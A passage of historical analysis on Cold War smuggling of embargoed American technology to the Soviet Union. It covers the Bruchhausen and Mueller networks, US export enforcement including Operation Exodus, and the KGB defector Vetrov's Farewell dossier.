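The goods went first to West Germany, where one of Bruchhausen's companies or an associate's firm received them. Executives there told themselves that they were not breaking German law because the crates were only passing through. Hans-Jürgen Koenig, who managed several of the companies, told investigators that he doubted this, since West Germany also required licences for goods in transit.

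Freight forwarders sent the goods on from West Germany to Switzerland or Austria. The drafting system reached Düsseldorf in May 1980 with papers naming a new recipient, a freight company at Zurich airport, although Elorg was the real customer. The Gasonics crates travelled by air to Munich, then by truck to Vienna. From there they were to fly to Amsterdam and on to Moscow with Aeroflot. But American customs officers had already filled the crates with sand. The Austrian associate opened one in Vienna to put in the manual, found the sand and cancelled the flight.

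The Soviets usually paid by letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the seller once he produces agreed documents, such as proof of shipment. This protected the smuggler, who could hardly sue in a Western court if Moscow refused to pay, and it meant Moscow did not have to trust him with cash in advance. Techma's contract named the Soviet Bank for Foreign Trade as the paying bank.

Diverters could charge very large mark-ups. Fairchild's price was roughly $165,000 a tester, so if the Elorg contract covered one machine of the same kind, Moscow had agreed to pay about nine times that. At Bruchhausen's trial in 1987, the prosecutor said the Soviets had paid him up to ten times the value of the equipment, according to a press report reproduced in *Werner Bruchhausen (born 1939)*. The Pentagon described the usual fees as lucrative but not outrageous, and said a diverter could raise them if the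 job became riskier.

The embargo created these profits. Koenig had planned to sell ordinary electronic components to Eastern Europe, but he found that customers there could easily get them from West Germany and Austria. The business wasn't worth pursuing, so he moved on to American chip-making equipment.

### Who carried the risk

The officers who dealt with diverters could stay in Moscow, where Western police could not reach them, whereas a spy's handler had to work near his source, as Marian Zacharski had done with William Bell. Officers and diverters negotiated in Moscow and often signed their contracts there. When they met elsewhere, they usually had legal business to discuss as well.

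After the order, Soviet officials had little contact with the trader. He set up the front companies and found, bought, stored and shipped the equipment. Sometimes he arranged for people to install and service it. If customs officers raided a warehouse, they would find his staff and his papers. The American indictment of August 1981 charged Bruchhausen, Maluta, their colleague Sabina Dorn Tittel and Dietmar Ulrichshofer, the Austrian who had found the sand, but no one from Elorg.

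The Pentagon concluded that customs and trade enforcement might work better against hired diverters than counterintelligence would. Surveillance of Soviet embassies would reveal little about operations that embassy officers weren't running.

Moscow still risked losing equipment that a factory was waiting for, and it had trouble getting machines repaired. In late 1979 a Soviet trading organisation sent back a broken tuner from an American microwave receiver. The tuner passed through Ulrichshofer and Bruchhausen's German company to a repair shop near Los Angeles, where customs agents seized it.

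### The Bruchhausen network

Bruchhausen set up four companies in southern California in October 1974, all at one address in Marina del Rey, and later added eight more. CTC used 18 other trading names. Between 1977 and 1980 it bought more than $10.5 million of equipment, most of it controlled, and made over 300 shipments. None of the shipments had the proper licences, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Money for the purchases came by wire from Düsseldorf, about $100,000 a week according to a receptionist who worked there in 1979.

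Lara Baker, a computer scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded that Bruchhausen's companies were working from a precise Soviet shopping list for a semiconductor plant. An American businessman who had visited Moscow as a consultant said he had seen that the Soviets had built such a plant and were equipping it with American machines. The prosecutor later claimed to reporters outside the court that equipment from Bruchhausen had raised the share of usable chips from 10 percent to 70 or 80 percent, though the figure may describe the best result at one plant.

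The network served other communist countries too. Koenig founded a company called Elmasch to sell to Eastern Europe. Its largest customer was Bulgaria, whose orders he gave the code 7200. Techma took over the Soviet trade from an older company whose managers no longer wanted their name on it. Executives avoided naming customers on the telephone because they were afraid someone was listening.

In February 1980, with Washington promising tighter controls after the invasion of Afghanistan, the group met in London to decide whether to change its methods. Maluta said that he had seen no increase in enforcement and that they did not need to change anything. He also mentioned that a Commerce Department agent had visited him. This was true, but his colleagues thought he had made it up to get more money.

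Maluta received $2,000 to $3,000 a month in salary and another $25,000 through a fictitious advertising account, and the group had set aside $150,000 for his lawyers in case of arrest. In May 1980 Bruchhausen and Koenig flew to Los Angeles without warning, searched the files and found that Maluta had been overcharging them by 10 to 20 percent. Koenig put the total at about $800,000. Bruchhausen fired Maluta and Tittel, and customs agents searched the offices within weeks.

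The secrecy that protected the group from the authorities probably made this fraud easier. Maluta and Tittel handled the buying in America, so their employers in Germany couldn't easily ask Fairchild what a machine had really cost.

A court convicted Maluta of export and tax offences, and Tittel pleaded guilty to similar charges and got two years. Bruchhausen stayed in Europe until British police arrested him in May 1985. After his extradition, American prosecutors tried him for wire fraud, arguing that he had cheated the manufacturers and the government by lying about where the goods were going. In 1987 the judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison and fined him $15,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Techno-Bandit Gets 15 Years for Illegal Exports to Soviet Bloc* reported his complaint that he felt like a pawn between the two superpowers. The next year he tried to escape from a federal prison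 by helicopter, but guards were waiting for it.

In 1992 the appeal court reversed the convictions. Judge Canby reasoned that the manufacturers had received the full price and had lost only their say over where the machines went after the sale, which was not property under the wire fraud law. The court did not doubt that Bruchhausen had run the scheme, and noted that other laws might cover it. A second judge agreed with the outcome but thought that tricking an owner into selling did deprive him of property, whatever the price.

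### Richard Mueller and the VAX computers

Richard Mueller, another West German, worked on a larger scale. He had supplied the Soviet bloc since the early 1970s, and by 1978 he dealt almost entirely with Soviet trade officials, whom he met in Moscow. Some of them were intelligence officers under cover. At one time he had more than 75 firms in Austria, France, Switzerland, Britain, the United States and West Germany. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars.

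Having so many firms helped Mueller because suppliers checked customers by name. In 1981 the US government put him on a list of people barred from buying American high technology. Time magazine reported that he went on to buy two new VAX 11/780 computers between 1981 and 1983 through Deutsche Integrated Time, a firm he controlled. The seller was the West German subsidiary of the computers' American maker, Digital Equipment Corporation. The computers later went missing.

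The VAX was a "superminicomputer", smaller than a mainframe but powerful enough to run the software that engineers used to design chips. The Soviet Union had bought the furnaces and testers but still copied most of its circuits from Western ones, so the VAX was a natural next purchase.

In late 1983 Mueller tried to send the Soviet Union seven VAX computers with related hardware and software, which his front companies in South Africa and West Germany had bought in the United States. A South African buyer probably looked less suspicious than one in Vienna, since South Africa was far from the Soviet bloc and hostile to communism. The computers then had to come back north by sea, and Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the equipment on the way. The rest may have reached the Soviet Union.

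By 1985 both West Germany and the United States wanted Mueller for illegal exports. The computers seized in West Germany went to the US Defense Department. Tech Monitor, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the department traded them to the Air Force for an old IBM machine, which it used to track export licences for sensitive goods.

### What the neutral countries offered

Both networks had most of their companies in countries that belonged to CoCom. West Germany was a good place to receive American electronics because it was a plausible destination for them. But a West German exporter needed a licence to send controlled goods to Moscow, so smugglers preferred to start the last part of the journey in a country outside the embargo. Sending an American machine east from Vienna still broke American re-export rules, but the Austrian government had made no promise in CoCom to stop it.

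Austria had been permanently neutral since 1955 and shared borders with Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Trade with the East was normal there. Ulrichshofer's electronics company in Vienna made about 80 percent of its sales in Eastern Europe, so a crate addressed to Moscow would not have looked odd. He also owned a firm just across the border in Bad Reichenhall, West Germany, which could receive American goods and truck them to Vienna. Austrian officials nonetheless told an American customs agent which flights Ulrichshofer had booked for the Gasonics crates.

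Switzerland had a much older policy of neutrality, and its 1951 agreement with Washington was only oral. Mueller had firms there, and one of the companies that Asselin linked to Bruchhausen traded electronics from Zurich. The city's international freight companies were also useful to smugglers. When goods arrived addressed to one of them, the papers no longer named the American exporter's original customer or the buyer in Moscow, so an investigator had to connect two separate shipments.

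Sweden stayed out of military alliances. Its 1951 promise on re-exports was unofficial, but the seizure of Mueller's equipment shows it was willing to act against diversions. Smugglers could still hide them among a great deal of ordinary trade. The CIA report listed Sweden and Austria among the countries with heavy concentrations of Soviet- and East European-owned firms.

Finland had the most delicate position because its 1948 treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union meant it had to keep any help it gave the embargo quiet. The long border between the two countries made Finland convenient for smugglers, since goods could cross directly into the Soviet Union. But neither Mueller nor Bruchhausen is known to have had a company there, and nothing in their cases suggests that Finland mattered as much as Austria or Switzerland.

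Neutral countries therefore helped smugglers but were not essential. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet computer device siezed on return to US* reported that a $70,000 system for analysing aerial and satellite photographs reached the Soviet Union through Britain, a founding member of CoCom.

### How many diverters were there?

By 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense knew of more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that had taken part in diversions. These firms were mainly private traders and their fronts, and were counted separately from the 300 or so Soviet-bloc companies that the CIA had found in Western Europe. Most of the diverted goods went through Europe, though the Soviets were increasingly using Asia.

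A count of firms is a poor guide to the number of smugglers. If the Pentagon included each of Mueller's 75 companies, he alone accounted for up to a quarter of the total, and Bruchhausen's companies would add many more. But the Pentagon thought many other firms had made a few deliveries and closed before anyone noticed them.

The cases that came to light were not typical of diversions. American officials first heard about Bruchhausen from anonymous letters to the consulate in Düsseldorf in 1977 and 1978, one signed "former employee". Manufacturers reported him because he was buying large, expensive machines and wouldn't let their engineers install them. The photograph system that had gone through Britain was discovered only because the Soviets asked its American maker to upgrade it, and federal agents seized it when it came back.

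Investigators were thus more likely to find a big operation that had run for years, employed people who might fall out with it, and dealt in machines that needed servicing. A trader who shipped a few boxes of memory chips and then shut down would have left much less evidence. Nearly half of the diversions that the Pentagon knew about involved computers or chip-making equipment. That share surely reflects Moscow's priorities, but it may also be high because those diversions were easier to notice.

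## How did customs officers and licensing systems catch diverters?

Western governments had several routine checks on controlled exports. Officials licensed the sale, the buyer's government certified the goods' destination, someone might visit the buyer to see the equipment in use, and inspectors could open the crates at the port. These checks worked best on exporters who declared what they were selling. Diverters like Werner Bruchhausen lied or never applied for a licence. Investigators caught Bruchhausen's network largely because his suppliers became suspicious.

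### Licences, certificates and visits

An American company that wanted to export a controlled machine applied to the Commerce Department for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use. For many sales it also needed an import certificate from the buyer's government. To get one, the buyer promised not to re-export the goods without permission. The exporting government could later ask for a delivery verification, in which officials in the buyer's country confirmed that the goods had arrived.

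These checks depended on the exporter applying for a licence. Bruchhausen's network shipped to West Germany without one, so officials had no certificate to check or delivery to verify. A delivery check might well have exposed him, because his German executives held that the goods never formally entered the country. Even a genuine verification proved only that a machine had arrived, and the buyer could still send it east later.

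The network got licences for its legal shipments. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published details of 19 foreign shipments that a Los Angeles freight forwarder handled for Bruchhausen's manager, Anatoli Maluta, over four months. Three went to India with valid licences and 16 went to West Germany without them. An official who looked only at licence files would have seen a small exporter obeying the rules.

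Checks on the end user could reveal more. The FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency had looked into Maluta's past for Fairchild and found nothing against him. In March 1980 Robert Rice, a Commerce Department agent, telephoned Fort Huachuca, the army base that Maluta had given as a destination, and learned that it had no contracts with Maluta.

Commerce could have done this a year earlier. In April 1979 the manufacturer Perkin-Elmer told the department that Maluta had ordered a Micralign, a machine used in making chips, and that the Soviets were reportedly offering several million dollars for one. An agent visited Maluta and asked for his records. Maluta said he knew little about export rules and cancelled the order. The department does not seem to have pursued him much further until Fairchild wrote to it in January 1980. By then he had ordered eight more Xincom testers.

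### A handful of inspectors

The Commerce Department was mainly responsible for enforcing controls on dual-use exports, but its Compliance Division had only five or six inspectors for the whole country. Five worked at Kennedy airport in New York, and one of them was usually travelling to other ports. Some airports and seaports went a year without a visit.

Exporters filed about 9 million declarations a year, stating the contents, value and destination of their shipments. In fiscal year 1981 the division reviewed 230,154 of them, or about 2.6 percent. Declarations that reached it through the Census Bureau were at least a month old, so most of the goods had already left. Some declarations may never have reached the files. Customs officers searched at Kennedy airport for the papers on a drafting system that Maluta had exported and found none.

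About eight Commerce Department agents investigated suspected violations, mostly by telephone and post. The department reported 258 "full-scale" investigations that year, though the head of the investigations branch admitted that one could be just a phone call or a letter. The investigations led to 145 warning letters, and the department referred three cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. The agents had no power to search, seize goods or make arrests, so they had to ask the Customs Service for help. But Commerce often withheld exporters' information from Customs because it interpreted a confidentiality rule very strictly. The Commerce Secretary relaxed this policy in March 1982.

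These criticisms came from the subcommittee's minority staff, who wanted to take enforcement away from Commerce and relied partly on anonymous officials. But the figures came mostly from the department or its managers. Lawrence Brady, the assistant secretary responsible, agreed that the staff had identified some fundamental problems, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US agencies vie in curbing exports*. He was already reorganising the division. Commerce planned to increase its enforcement resources by 40 percent, open offices in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and put Theodore Wu, the prosecutor in the Bruchhausen case, in charge.

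### Operation Exodus

The Customs Service began its own programme, Operation Exodus, in October 1981. Its commissioner, William von Raab, told the Senate subcommittee in May 1982 that 125 inspectors, 50 special agents and 25 support staff worked on it full time. They could call on nearly 4,000 other inspectors and almost 600 other agents.

Exodus teams examined cargo at airports, seaports and land borders. When they found a suspicious shipment, they contacted a command centre in Washington, which checked whether the goods needed a licence, whether any licence was valid, and whether the companies involved were already under suspicion. Customs and Commerce staff also searched old licence applications for links between companies, so inspectors knew which names and routes to look for.

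In its first seven months or so, Exodus made more than 300 seizures, worth over $20 million, and opened more than 40 major criminal investigations. The goods included lasers and computers on their way to the Soviet Union. The seizure total overstates how much technology Customs kept from the Soviets, because the programme also enforced other sanctions. Many of the seizures in March 1982 followed a new embargo on Libya, and a week before von Raab testified, officers had seized 32 aircraft engines bound for Argentina.

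The value of the seizures also needs some caution. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, examined the statistics of Customs investigators in 1979 and found that 90 percent of the seizure value they claimed came from temporary seizures, after which they returned the goods to the alleged violators. GAO's review covered customs work in general, before Exodus existed, but it is a good reason to ask how much of the $20 million the government kept.

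Exporters also had reason to worry that Exodus would delay legal sales. An inspector who didn't know whether a machine needed a licence could hold it while he found out. Von Raab had placed some of his staff in the Commerce Department partly to reduce these delays. But he also showed the senators a chart of detentions and called it an accurate measure of his teams' activity, even though holding a lawful shipment would also raise the count.

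Von Raab gave the subcommittee no total for convictions, and the penalties in one case his officials described were small. II Industries, a southern California company, had illegally exported chip-making equipment in a case involving the smuggler Richard Mueller. The court fined the company $10,000 and three individuals $25,000 each. Mueller was in West Germany, and the United States could not extradite people for export offences. That restriction probably explains why prosecutors later charged Bruchhausen with wire fraud.

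Commerce officials complained privately to The Christian Science Monitor that Exodus was a "showboat operation". Customs officials thought bureaucracy at Commerce got in the way of law enforcement. In a 1980 memorandum, Customs accused Commerce of making inquiries through American embassies without telling the customs attachés there, and of compromising their foreign sources.

### The crates of sand

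The best-known interception of the period came before Exodus. In spring 1980 Maluta had two shipments ready to leave Los Angeles: the drafting system and the two Gasonics machines. Investigators wanted to learn where the shipments were going, so they let the drafting system leave on 1 May and tracked it to Düsseldorf, where German customs officers seized it on 16 May. The Soviets would have got the system if the investigators had lost track of it.

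Wu chose a safer method for the other shipment, which reached Los Angeles airport on 5 May. He told customs officers to seize the machines and send two similar crates filled with sand. Officials at Commerce headquarters opposed the idea and refused to pay the estimated $10,000. The Customs Service paid instead, and it cost considerably less.

The crates left Munich for Vienna on 23 May, a week after German customs officers searched one of Bruchhausen's companies. They were bound for Mashpriborintorg, a Soviet state purchasing agency, but got no further than Vienna, where Dietmar Ulrichshofer found the sand on the evening of 3 June.

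The Christian Science Monitor dated this discovery to 3 June 1981, but it must have happened in 1980. Fred Asselin's summary for the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations gives no year for the June entry, but the events leading up to it, including the flight on 1 May and the search on 16 May, are all dated 1980. The confusion may have arisen because investigators also interviewed members of the network in June 1981.

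Weiss told a similar story, in which the Commerce Department discovered that the KGB was using a dummy company to buy an embargoed computer, and officials replaced the computer with sandbags and a rude note. He gave no date but placed the story among events of the early and mid-1970s. According to the podcast Malicious Life, customs officers replaced chipmaking equipment with about 6,000 pounds of sand in 1982, after a tip from Weiss and a group of like-minded officials.

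In April 1982, an informant led the American customs attaché in Mexico City to a scanner that could track troop movements from the air. Smugglers had flown it out of the United States on a company jet and booked it to Zurich as photographic equipment from Panama. The Zurich flight stopped in Houston, where customs agents replaced the scanner with sandbags and let the shipment continue. Two days later, agents searched the exporter's offices in Los Angeles and found two computers and papers showing that the real destination was Moscow.

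The podcast's story therefore combines the cargo of the 1980 case with the date of the 1982 case. The computer in Weiss's account matches neither case. He may have misremembered the Gasonics case, or there may have been an earlier swap that left no public record. Customs officers certainly made such swaps more than twice. In May 1984, *Concrete switch* in The Press reported that they had sent Moscow a block of concrete in place of an American seismograph that could detect nuclear tests.

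### Winning over the neutral countries

The Gasonics operation depended on help from Austria, which was outside CoCom. By May 1982 the US Customs Service had formal mutual assistance agreements with Canada, France, Mexico, West Germany and Austria. Von Raab thought foreign police were more comfortable with his officers than with Commerce officials, who also enforced American antitrust and anti-boycott laws that other countries disliked. But a customs agreement only made it easier to cooperate on particular cases, and did not make Austria control what its companies sold.

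Washington used its export licences to put pressure on countries outside CoCom. Companies in Austria, Sweden and Switzerland needed American components and computers, so slow licensing could hold up their production. Washington had already used such delays against Sweden and Switzerland in 1951. In 1985 Congress added an incentive, allowing countries outside CoCom that adopted similar controls to get the same easier licensing as members.

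Austria and Sweden tightened their rules on re-exporting foreign high technology in the mid-1980s. Switzerland already issued import certificates for controlled goods, so it had less to change. By the early 1990s all three countries qualified for easier treatment.

It is hard to tell how much of this the licensing offer achieved. Austrian officials were already helping American agents in 1980, and Sweden seized some of Mueller's computers in 1983, both before the new law. Fear of losing American supplies may have influenced both countries, but so may a dislike of smugglers.

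### Tips, inspections and intelligence

In the Bruchhausen case, the useful leads came mostly from people in business. The first leads were anonymous letters, which the Commerce Department did not follow up. The security manager at Watkins-Johnson, which made microwave receivers, noticed that his customer had used five names in five years. Applied Materials, which sold the Gasonics machines, became suspicious when Maluta would not explain what they were for. The freight forwarder showed agents the crates and gave them the shipping papers. An insider also later exposed Toshiba Machine's sale of milling machines.

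Suppliers could notice warning signs that customs forms did not record, such as a buyer refusing installation of expensive machines. But they also had a financial reason to accept weak explanations. Watkins-Johnson reported Maluta even though it had nearly $1 million of orders pending from him. Fairchild's sales manager recommended resuming deliveries after the background checks, and Gasonics handed over its machines after Maluta signed a statement that they would stay in the United States.

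The FBI tried to encourage more reports by visiting companies and warning them about foreign intelligence services. By May 1982 it had visited 6,000 of the roughly 11,000 companies that had, or might have, secret defence contracts. This was sensible protection against spies, but diverters also wanted ordinary industrial equipment, whose makers might have no secret contracts and so might not be visited.

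Port inspections were better at finding false paperwork than diversions. Von Raab said his teams mostly found goods with misleading descriptions or invalid licences, while intelligence and investigation usually uncovered outright smuggling and diversion. Other customs officials told The Christian Science Monitor that the real strength of Exodus was its contacts among exporters, importers and foreign customs services. Inspections could still turn up a document or company name for investigators to follow.

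In October 1981 the Director of Central Intelligence told senators that American intelligence agencies had played only a marginal role in controlling technology exports and had treated the work as a secondary priority at best. He added that the departments responsible for the controls had not made the best use of the help available. At the Commerce Department this was partly because the Compliance Division's intelligence branch had no secure telephone. The CIA set up a centre to assess technology losses, and intelligence from France later led to the expulsion of many Soviet spies.

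Tips from businesses therefore look like the most productive source in the public cases. Intelligence may have mattered more than those cases suggest, because officials could describe a tip from Fairchild more freely than one from a secret agent, and von Raab told the senators he could not publicly discuss most of his investigations.

### How much went undetected?

Detected diversions give a minimum for the amount of smuggling and show which goods smugglers wanted and which routes they used. They are much less useful for estimating the total, because the number of detections depends on both how hard officials look and how much smugglers send.

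Exodus detentions rose sharply in February 1982 because formal inspection teams had started work, so the rise isn't evidence that smuggling had increased. Rule changes also affected the counts. GAO reported in 1993 that detentions and seizures were falling, and that Commerce's total enforcement results had dropped from 20 to 14. Both agencies attributed the decline in results partly to looser controls after the Soviet bloc broke up, which left fewer goods illegal to export.

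Commerce Department inspectors found 10,649 apparent discrepancies in the 230,154 declarations they reviewed in 1981. Applying that rate to the declarations nobody reviewed would give an unreliable estimate of about 400,000 more, because the inspectors worked mostly at one airport and did not choose declarations at random. Many of the discrepancies may also have been clerical errors, and Maluta's false declarations might have looked normal. A random sample of crates would have given a better estimate, provided inspectors opened them and could recognise what was inside.

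In a few cases, we can compare what officials caught with what they missed. The Bruchhausen network had already sent nearly all of its 300 or more illegal shipments by the time agents stopped the drafting system and the Gasonics machines. In the Mueller case, the authorities recovered seven of 15 containers, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. We can't generalize from these proportions to all smuggling, because both operations were unusually large and investigators eventually found them.

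If Perkin-Elmer's information was right, the Soviets were willing to pay more than ten times the normal price for a Micralign, which was a little over $150,000. A premium that large suggests that the controls made the machine hard to get, even though officials caught few of the people supplying such equipment. It does not show how many machines got through, and Western governments needed Soviet records to learn that.

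## What did the Farewell dossier reveal, and how did the West use it?

Some of those records reached the West in 1981 and early 1982, when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer in Moscow, gave French intelligence thousands of documents on Soviet technology collection. The French code-named him Farewell. Until then, American intelligence knew little about how the Soviet programme worked, largely because nobody had assigned it to investigate.

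### Why American intelligence missed it

Intelligence agencies work from lists of questions that their government wants answered. In the early 1970s, according to Weiss, no American list covered technology transfer or scientific espionage, and the agencies had few if any sources on either. He and a handful of other officials suspected a Soviet plan because of what they had seen firsthand. In 1972, for instance, Soviet buyers quietly bought a quarter of the American grain harvest while eavesdropping on grain dealers' telephone calls. Soviet engineers also had a long record of copying foreign designs, including the American B-29 bomber and a Rolls-Royce jet engine.

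The officials who set intelligence priorities told Weiss's group that there was no evidence of a grand design, that such a plan was not usual Soviet practice, and that they had no sources and no interest. This was circular, since the agencies lacked evidence partly because they were not looking for it. But their doubt was also reasonable, because a visitor who picked up metal samples on his shoes at Boeing was clearly stealing but might have been acting on his own initiative.

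*Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) recounts how an official named Helene Boatner called Weiss about a Soviet computer delegation and said she would lose her job if her managers knew. They formed an informal group of about 30 people from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies who shared their worries.

Official interest grew slowly. The White House was asking the CIA about covert collection by December 1976, and under President Carter the agency assigned staff to study how Western computers were reaching Soviet defence plants. Carter also ordered the first broad study of technology transfer, but it hardly touched on espionage. By 1981, US officials knew that the Soviets were getting embargoed equipment, but not how they chose what to get.

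### Vetrov and the French

The KGB recruited Vetrov, an engineer, in 1959. He collected technology in Paris from 1965 to 1970 and crashed his car there after drinking. Jacques Prévost, a senior employee of the French electronics company Thomson-CSF, helped him hide the accident from his superiors, and the two became friends. French counterintelligence tried to recruit Vetrov and failed. A later posting to Canada ended early, apparently over misconduct, and he went to work in Moscow for the KGB's Directorate T.

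Vetrov's job was to evaluate what the KGB's Line X officers sent home from abroad. He also prepared the files that senior officials read before approving new operations, according to *Affaire Farewell* (2021), an account from AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans. Because the KGB normally kept its departments' secrets apart, some professionals later doubted that one man could have known so many names. *Affaire Farewell* responds that top-secret papers were taken from their safes and kept on Vetrov's desk for several days before being returned.

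Vetrov contacted the French in late 1980 or early 1981 through people he knew from Paris. He chose the DST, France's domestic counterintelligence service, over its foreign intelligence service. The DST was not supposed to operate abroad and had no network in Moscow, but the KGB was watching for officers of the foreign service, and Vetrov believed the KGB had also penetrated that service.

The DST improvised its contact with Vetrov, first through a French businessman in Moscow and then through a military attaché and his wife. According to *How the Cold War was won... by the French* (Lichfield, 2009), Vetrov and the attaché's wife swapped shopping baskets in a Moscow market. The DST chose an English code name, Farewell, so that the KGB would suspect the British or the Americans if it ever heard the name.

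The Americans supplied the technology for his camera, and at first only they could develop the film. Oleson writes that the CIA also helped the French avoid KGB surveillance in Moscow. The AASSDN account denies that Americans took any part in handling him there, arguing that the operation depended on staying simple.

President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source in a private meeting around the Ottawa summit of July 1981. Mitterrand had just brought communists into his government, which worried Washington, and the French veterans think sharing Vetrov's material ended the tension. About 70 percent of the information concerned the United States, so Reagan had good reason to be grateful.

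### Why he did it, and how the KGB found out

Weiss says that Vetrov volunteered for ideological reasons. Raymond Nart, who ran the case from Paris, described him to Lichfield as an "uncontrollable man" who loved the French language and never asked for money or a new life in the West. Sergei Kostin and Eric Raynaud, who interviewed Vetrov's wife and mistress for their biography, found that he drank, had trouble at work and needed money. According to the CIA's review of the biography in *Intel Officers Bookshelf 56.2*, they also claim that he had already accepted an offer from a foreign service in Canada, though they could not learn whether anything came of it.

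These accounts are more compatible than they look. Vetrov had written a report on how to improve his directorate's work, and his superiors had ignored it. He had also seen how people lived in France. He could have resented his bosses, despised the system and needed money all at once, and he does seem to have eventually taken 25,500 rubles from the French, about four years' salary. Everyone who has described his motives also had some stake in how they were seen. The French veterans wanted to honour him, and Soviet officials wanted to discredit him.

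In February 1982 Vetrov stabbed his mistress, who survived, and killed a man who came upon them. Weiss and Oleson identify the dead man as a KGB officer, but Lichfield says he was a policeman. In the official Soviet version, the woman had found stolen documents in Vetrov's jacket and was blackmailing him. According to Oleson, Vetrov panicked when someone knocked on the car window because he thought he was about to be arrested for spying. A court sentenced him to 12 years for the killing. The DST knew only that he had stopped coming to meetings until that autumn, when the Americans told it why.

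The KGB seems to have discovered Vetrov's treason in stages. According to Kostin and Raynaud, a mole had passed on clues that Directorate T's papers were reaching Washington, and few people besides Vetrov had access to those papers. The KGB also intercepted a note he wrote from prison asking his wife to contact his French friends. Interrogators promised that he would get only a prison term if he confessed, but the authorities executed him after he did.

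The French veterans date the discovery to April 1983, after France had expelled 47 Soviet officials whom Vetrov had named. This fits with the intercepted letter, because the expulsions would have shown the KGB that someone had handed over a list, and the letter pointed to Vetrov.

Sources also disagree about when he died. Weiss gives 1983 and Oleson gives January 1983, while the CIA reviewer and a French library's catalogue entry for *L'affaire Farewell* by Nart and Debain (2013) give 1985. The later date is more likely, because he can't have died in January 1983 if the expulsions that April helped to expose him.

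### What the documents held

Most accounts say the dossier contained nearly 4,000 documents, although Lichfield counts more than 3,000 pages and Oleson about 4,000. It included Directorate T's summaries of its results and unmet needs, as well as annual reports from the VPK.

Western governments already suspected that the Soviets were stealing a great deal. According to the AASSDN account, the planning behind the theft surprised them more than the amount stolen. Weiss's critics had wanted evidence of a grand design, and the VPK's yearly cycle of requests, collection and reports was such a design.

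Weiss said the papers confirmed his worst fears. He saw losses in radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors, and concluded that Soviet military and civilian researchers relied largely on Western science. He also reported that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. The VPK's figures seem much lower, since all its collectors together met only about a third of requirements in any one year. But the VPK renewed unmet requirements, so Line X could have filled most of its share over several years. The papers also showed that Soviet computing was further behind than the CIA had thought, which is some evidence that copying had not closed the gap.

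Vetrov also said he attended a meeting with Leonid Brezhnev after the first American space shuttle flight, where officials called the shuttle a potentially mortal threat. When asked whether Soviet industry could respond, they said it could if it stopped all its other programmes.

The names were the most immediately useful part of the dossier. Weiss counted more than 200 Line X officers in 10 KGB stations, and the French veterans report 222 officers under diplomatic cover plus 70 clandestine agents of Directorate T. The Pentagon later estimated that nearly 300 Line X officers were serving abroad, so Vetrov had probably identified most of them.

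Vetrov knew much less about the Westerners who were spying for the Soviets. The dossier contained more than 100 leads to recruited sources, but he did not know their identities and could only help describe them. Investigators had to work backwards from the stolen papers. Oleson explains that many were technical reports marked with a date and a place, so a security officer could find out who had had access to them. The leads were probably far from complete. Oleson quotes a count of at least 77 agents and 42 trusted contacts working for Directorate T inside American companies and laboratories in 1975 alone.

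This method helped identify spies. Oleson credits Vetrov with exposing Pierre Bourdiol, a French engineer who had passed the KGB information on the Ariane rocket, and Manfred Rotsch, the KGB's agent at Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm. Oleson also credits Vetrov with the arrest of Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer, but this is less certain because Gerhardt worked for the GRU, and Directorate T would not normally have known about GRU agents.

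The arrests also help to answer French suspicions that Vetrov was not a genuine source. By 1985 Mitterrand believed that the CIA had invented Vetrov to test whether a socialist president would share what he learned. Yves Bonnet, the head of the DST, lost his job that summer after the story appeared in the French press. Others in French intelligence thought that Vetrov was a Soviet plant. The CIA could hardly have invented the KGB agents whom French and West German police caught, and it is hard to see what Moscow could have gained that was worth giving up its networks.

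### Briefings, expulsions and public reports

Technology transfer quickly became a priority in Washington. The CIA set up its Technology Transfer Intelligence Center, and the Pentagon formed groups to assess the damage and look for ways to tighten the controls. In January 1983 Reagan approved a directive on relations with the Soviet Union that stressed preventing the loss of technology. Weiss attributed that emphasis to Vetrov's reports. He also proposed using the list of unmet requirements to supply the KGB with products altered to fail.

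Most of the officers Vetrov had named were working in allied countries, so his information was useful only if the allies acted on it. The CIA's deputy director went to Europe to brief NATO governments and their intelligence services. According to Weiss, these meetings led to the "expulsion or compromise" of about 200 Soviet officers and their sources.

France made the largest public move in April 1983, when it expelled 47 Soviets. These were a third of the 141 expulsions that the Pentagon counted across 25 countries that year. One of the 47 was Alexander Avdeev, a young diplomat who later returned to Paris as Russia's ambassador.

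Some accounts inflate the numbers. Oleson writes that other countries expelled another 150 Line X officers over the next year, and that the KGB withdrew 200 more before anyone could arrest or expel them. With the French cases, that would make almost 400 officers, about 100 more than the Pentagon thought Line X had abroad. The figure of 150 also conflicts with the Pentagon's count for 1983, which leaves only 94 expulsions outside France, across every service. It may be a worldwide total that includes the French 47.

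The American government also told the public about the Soviet program, in two steps. In April 1982 it published a report describing a massive global effort to acquire Western technology, which went to Congress the following month. The report probably drew on Vetrov's papers but disclosed few of their details. France was still trying to find out what had happened to him, and publishing the VPK's internal totals would have pointed to a source in Moscow.

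The white paper of September 1985 printed those totals and examples of individual requirements. By then Vetrov was probably dead and the French press had published the story, so Washington had less to protect. The Office of the Secretary of Defense said that the first report had already pushed Western governments to work harder on counterintelligence and export control. They had since added some items to the CoCom embargo list, begun screening visiting scientists from the Soviet bloc, and started reviewing government publications before release. AASSDN's *Quelles conséquences géopolitiques de l’affaire Farewell ?* (2021) reports that the lawyer Bertrand Warusfel told a 2012 conference in Paris that legal buying became steadily harder for the Soviet Union after the CoCom agreement of 1984–85.

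### Did Line X collapse?

Weiss went much further, claiming that the expulsions caused "the collapse of Line X operations in Europe" and that the heart of Soviet technology collection "crumbled and would not recover". He acknowledged only that some military intelligence officers had escaped.

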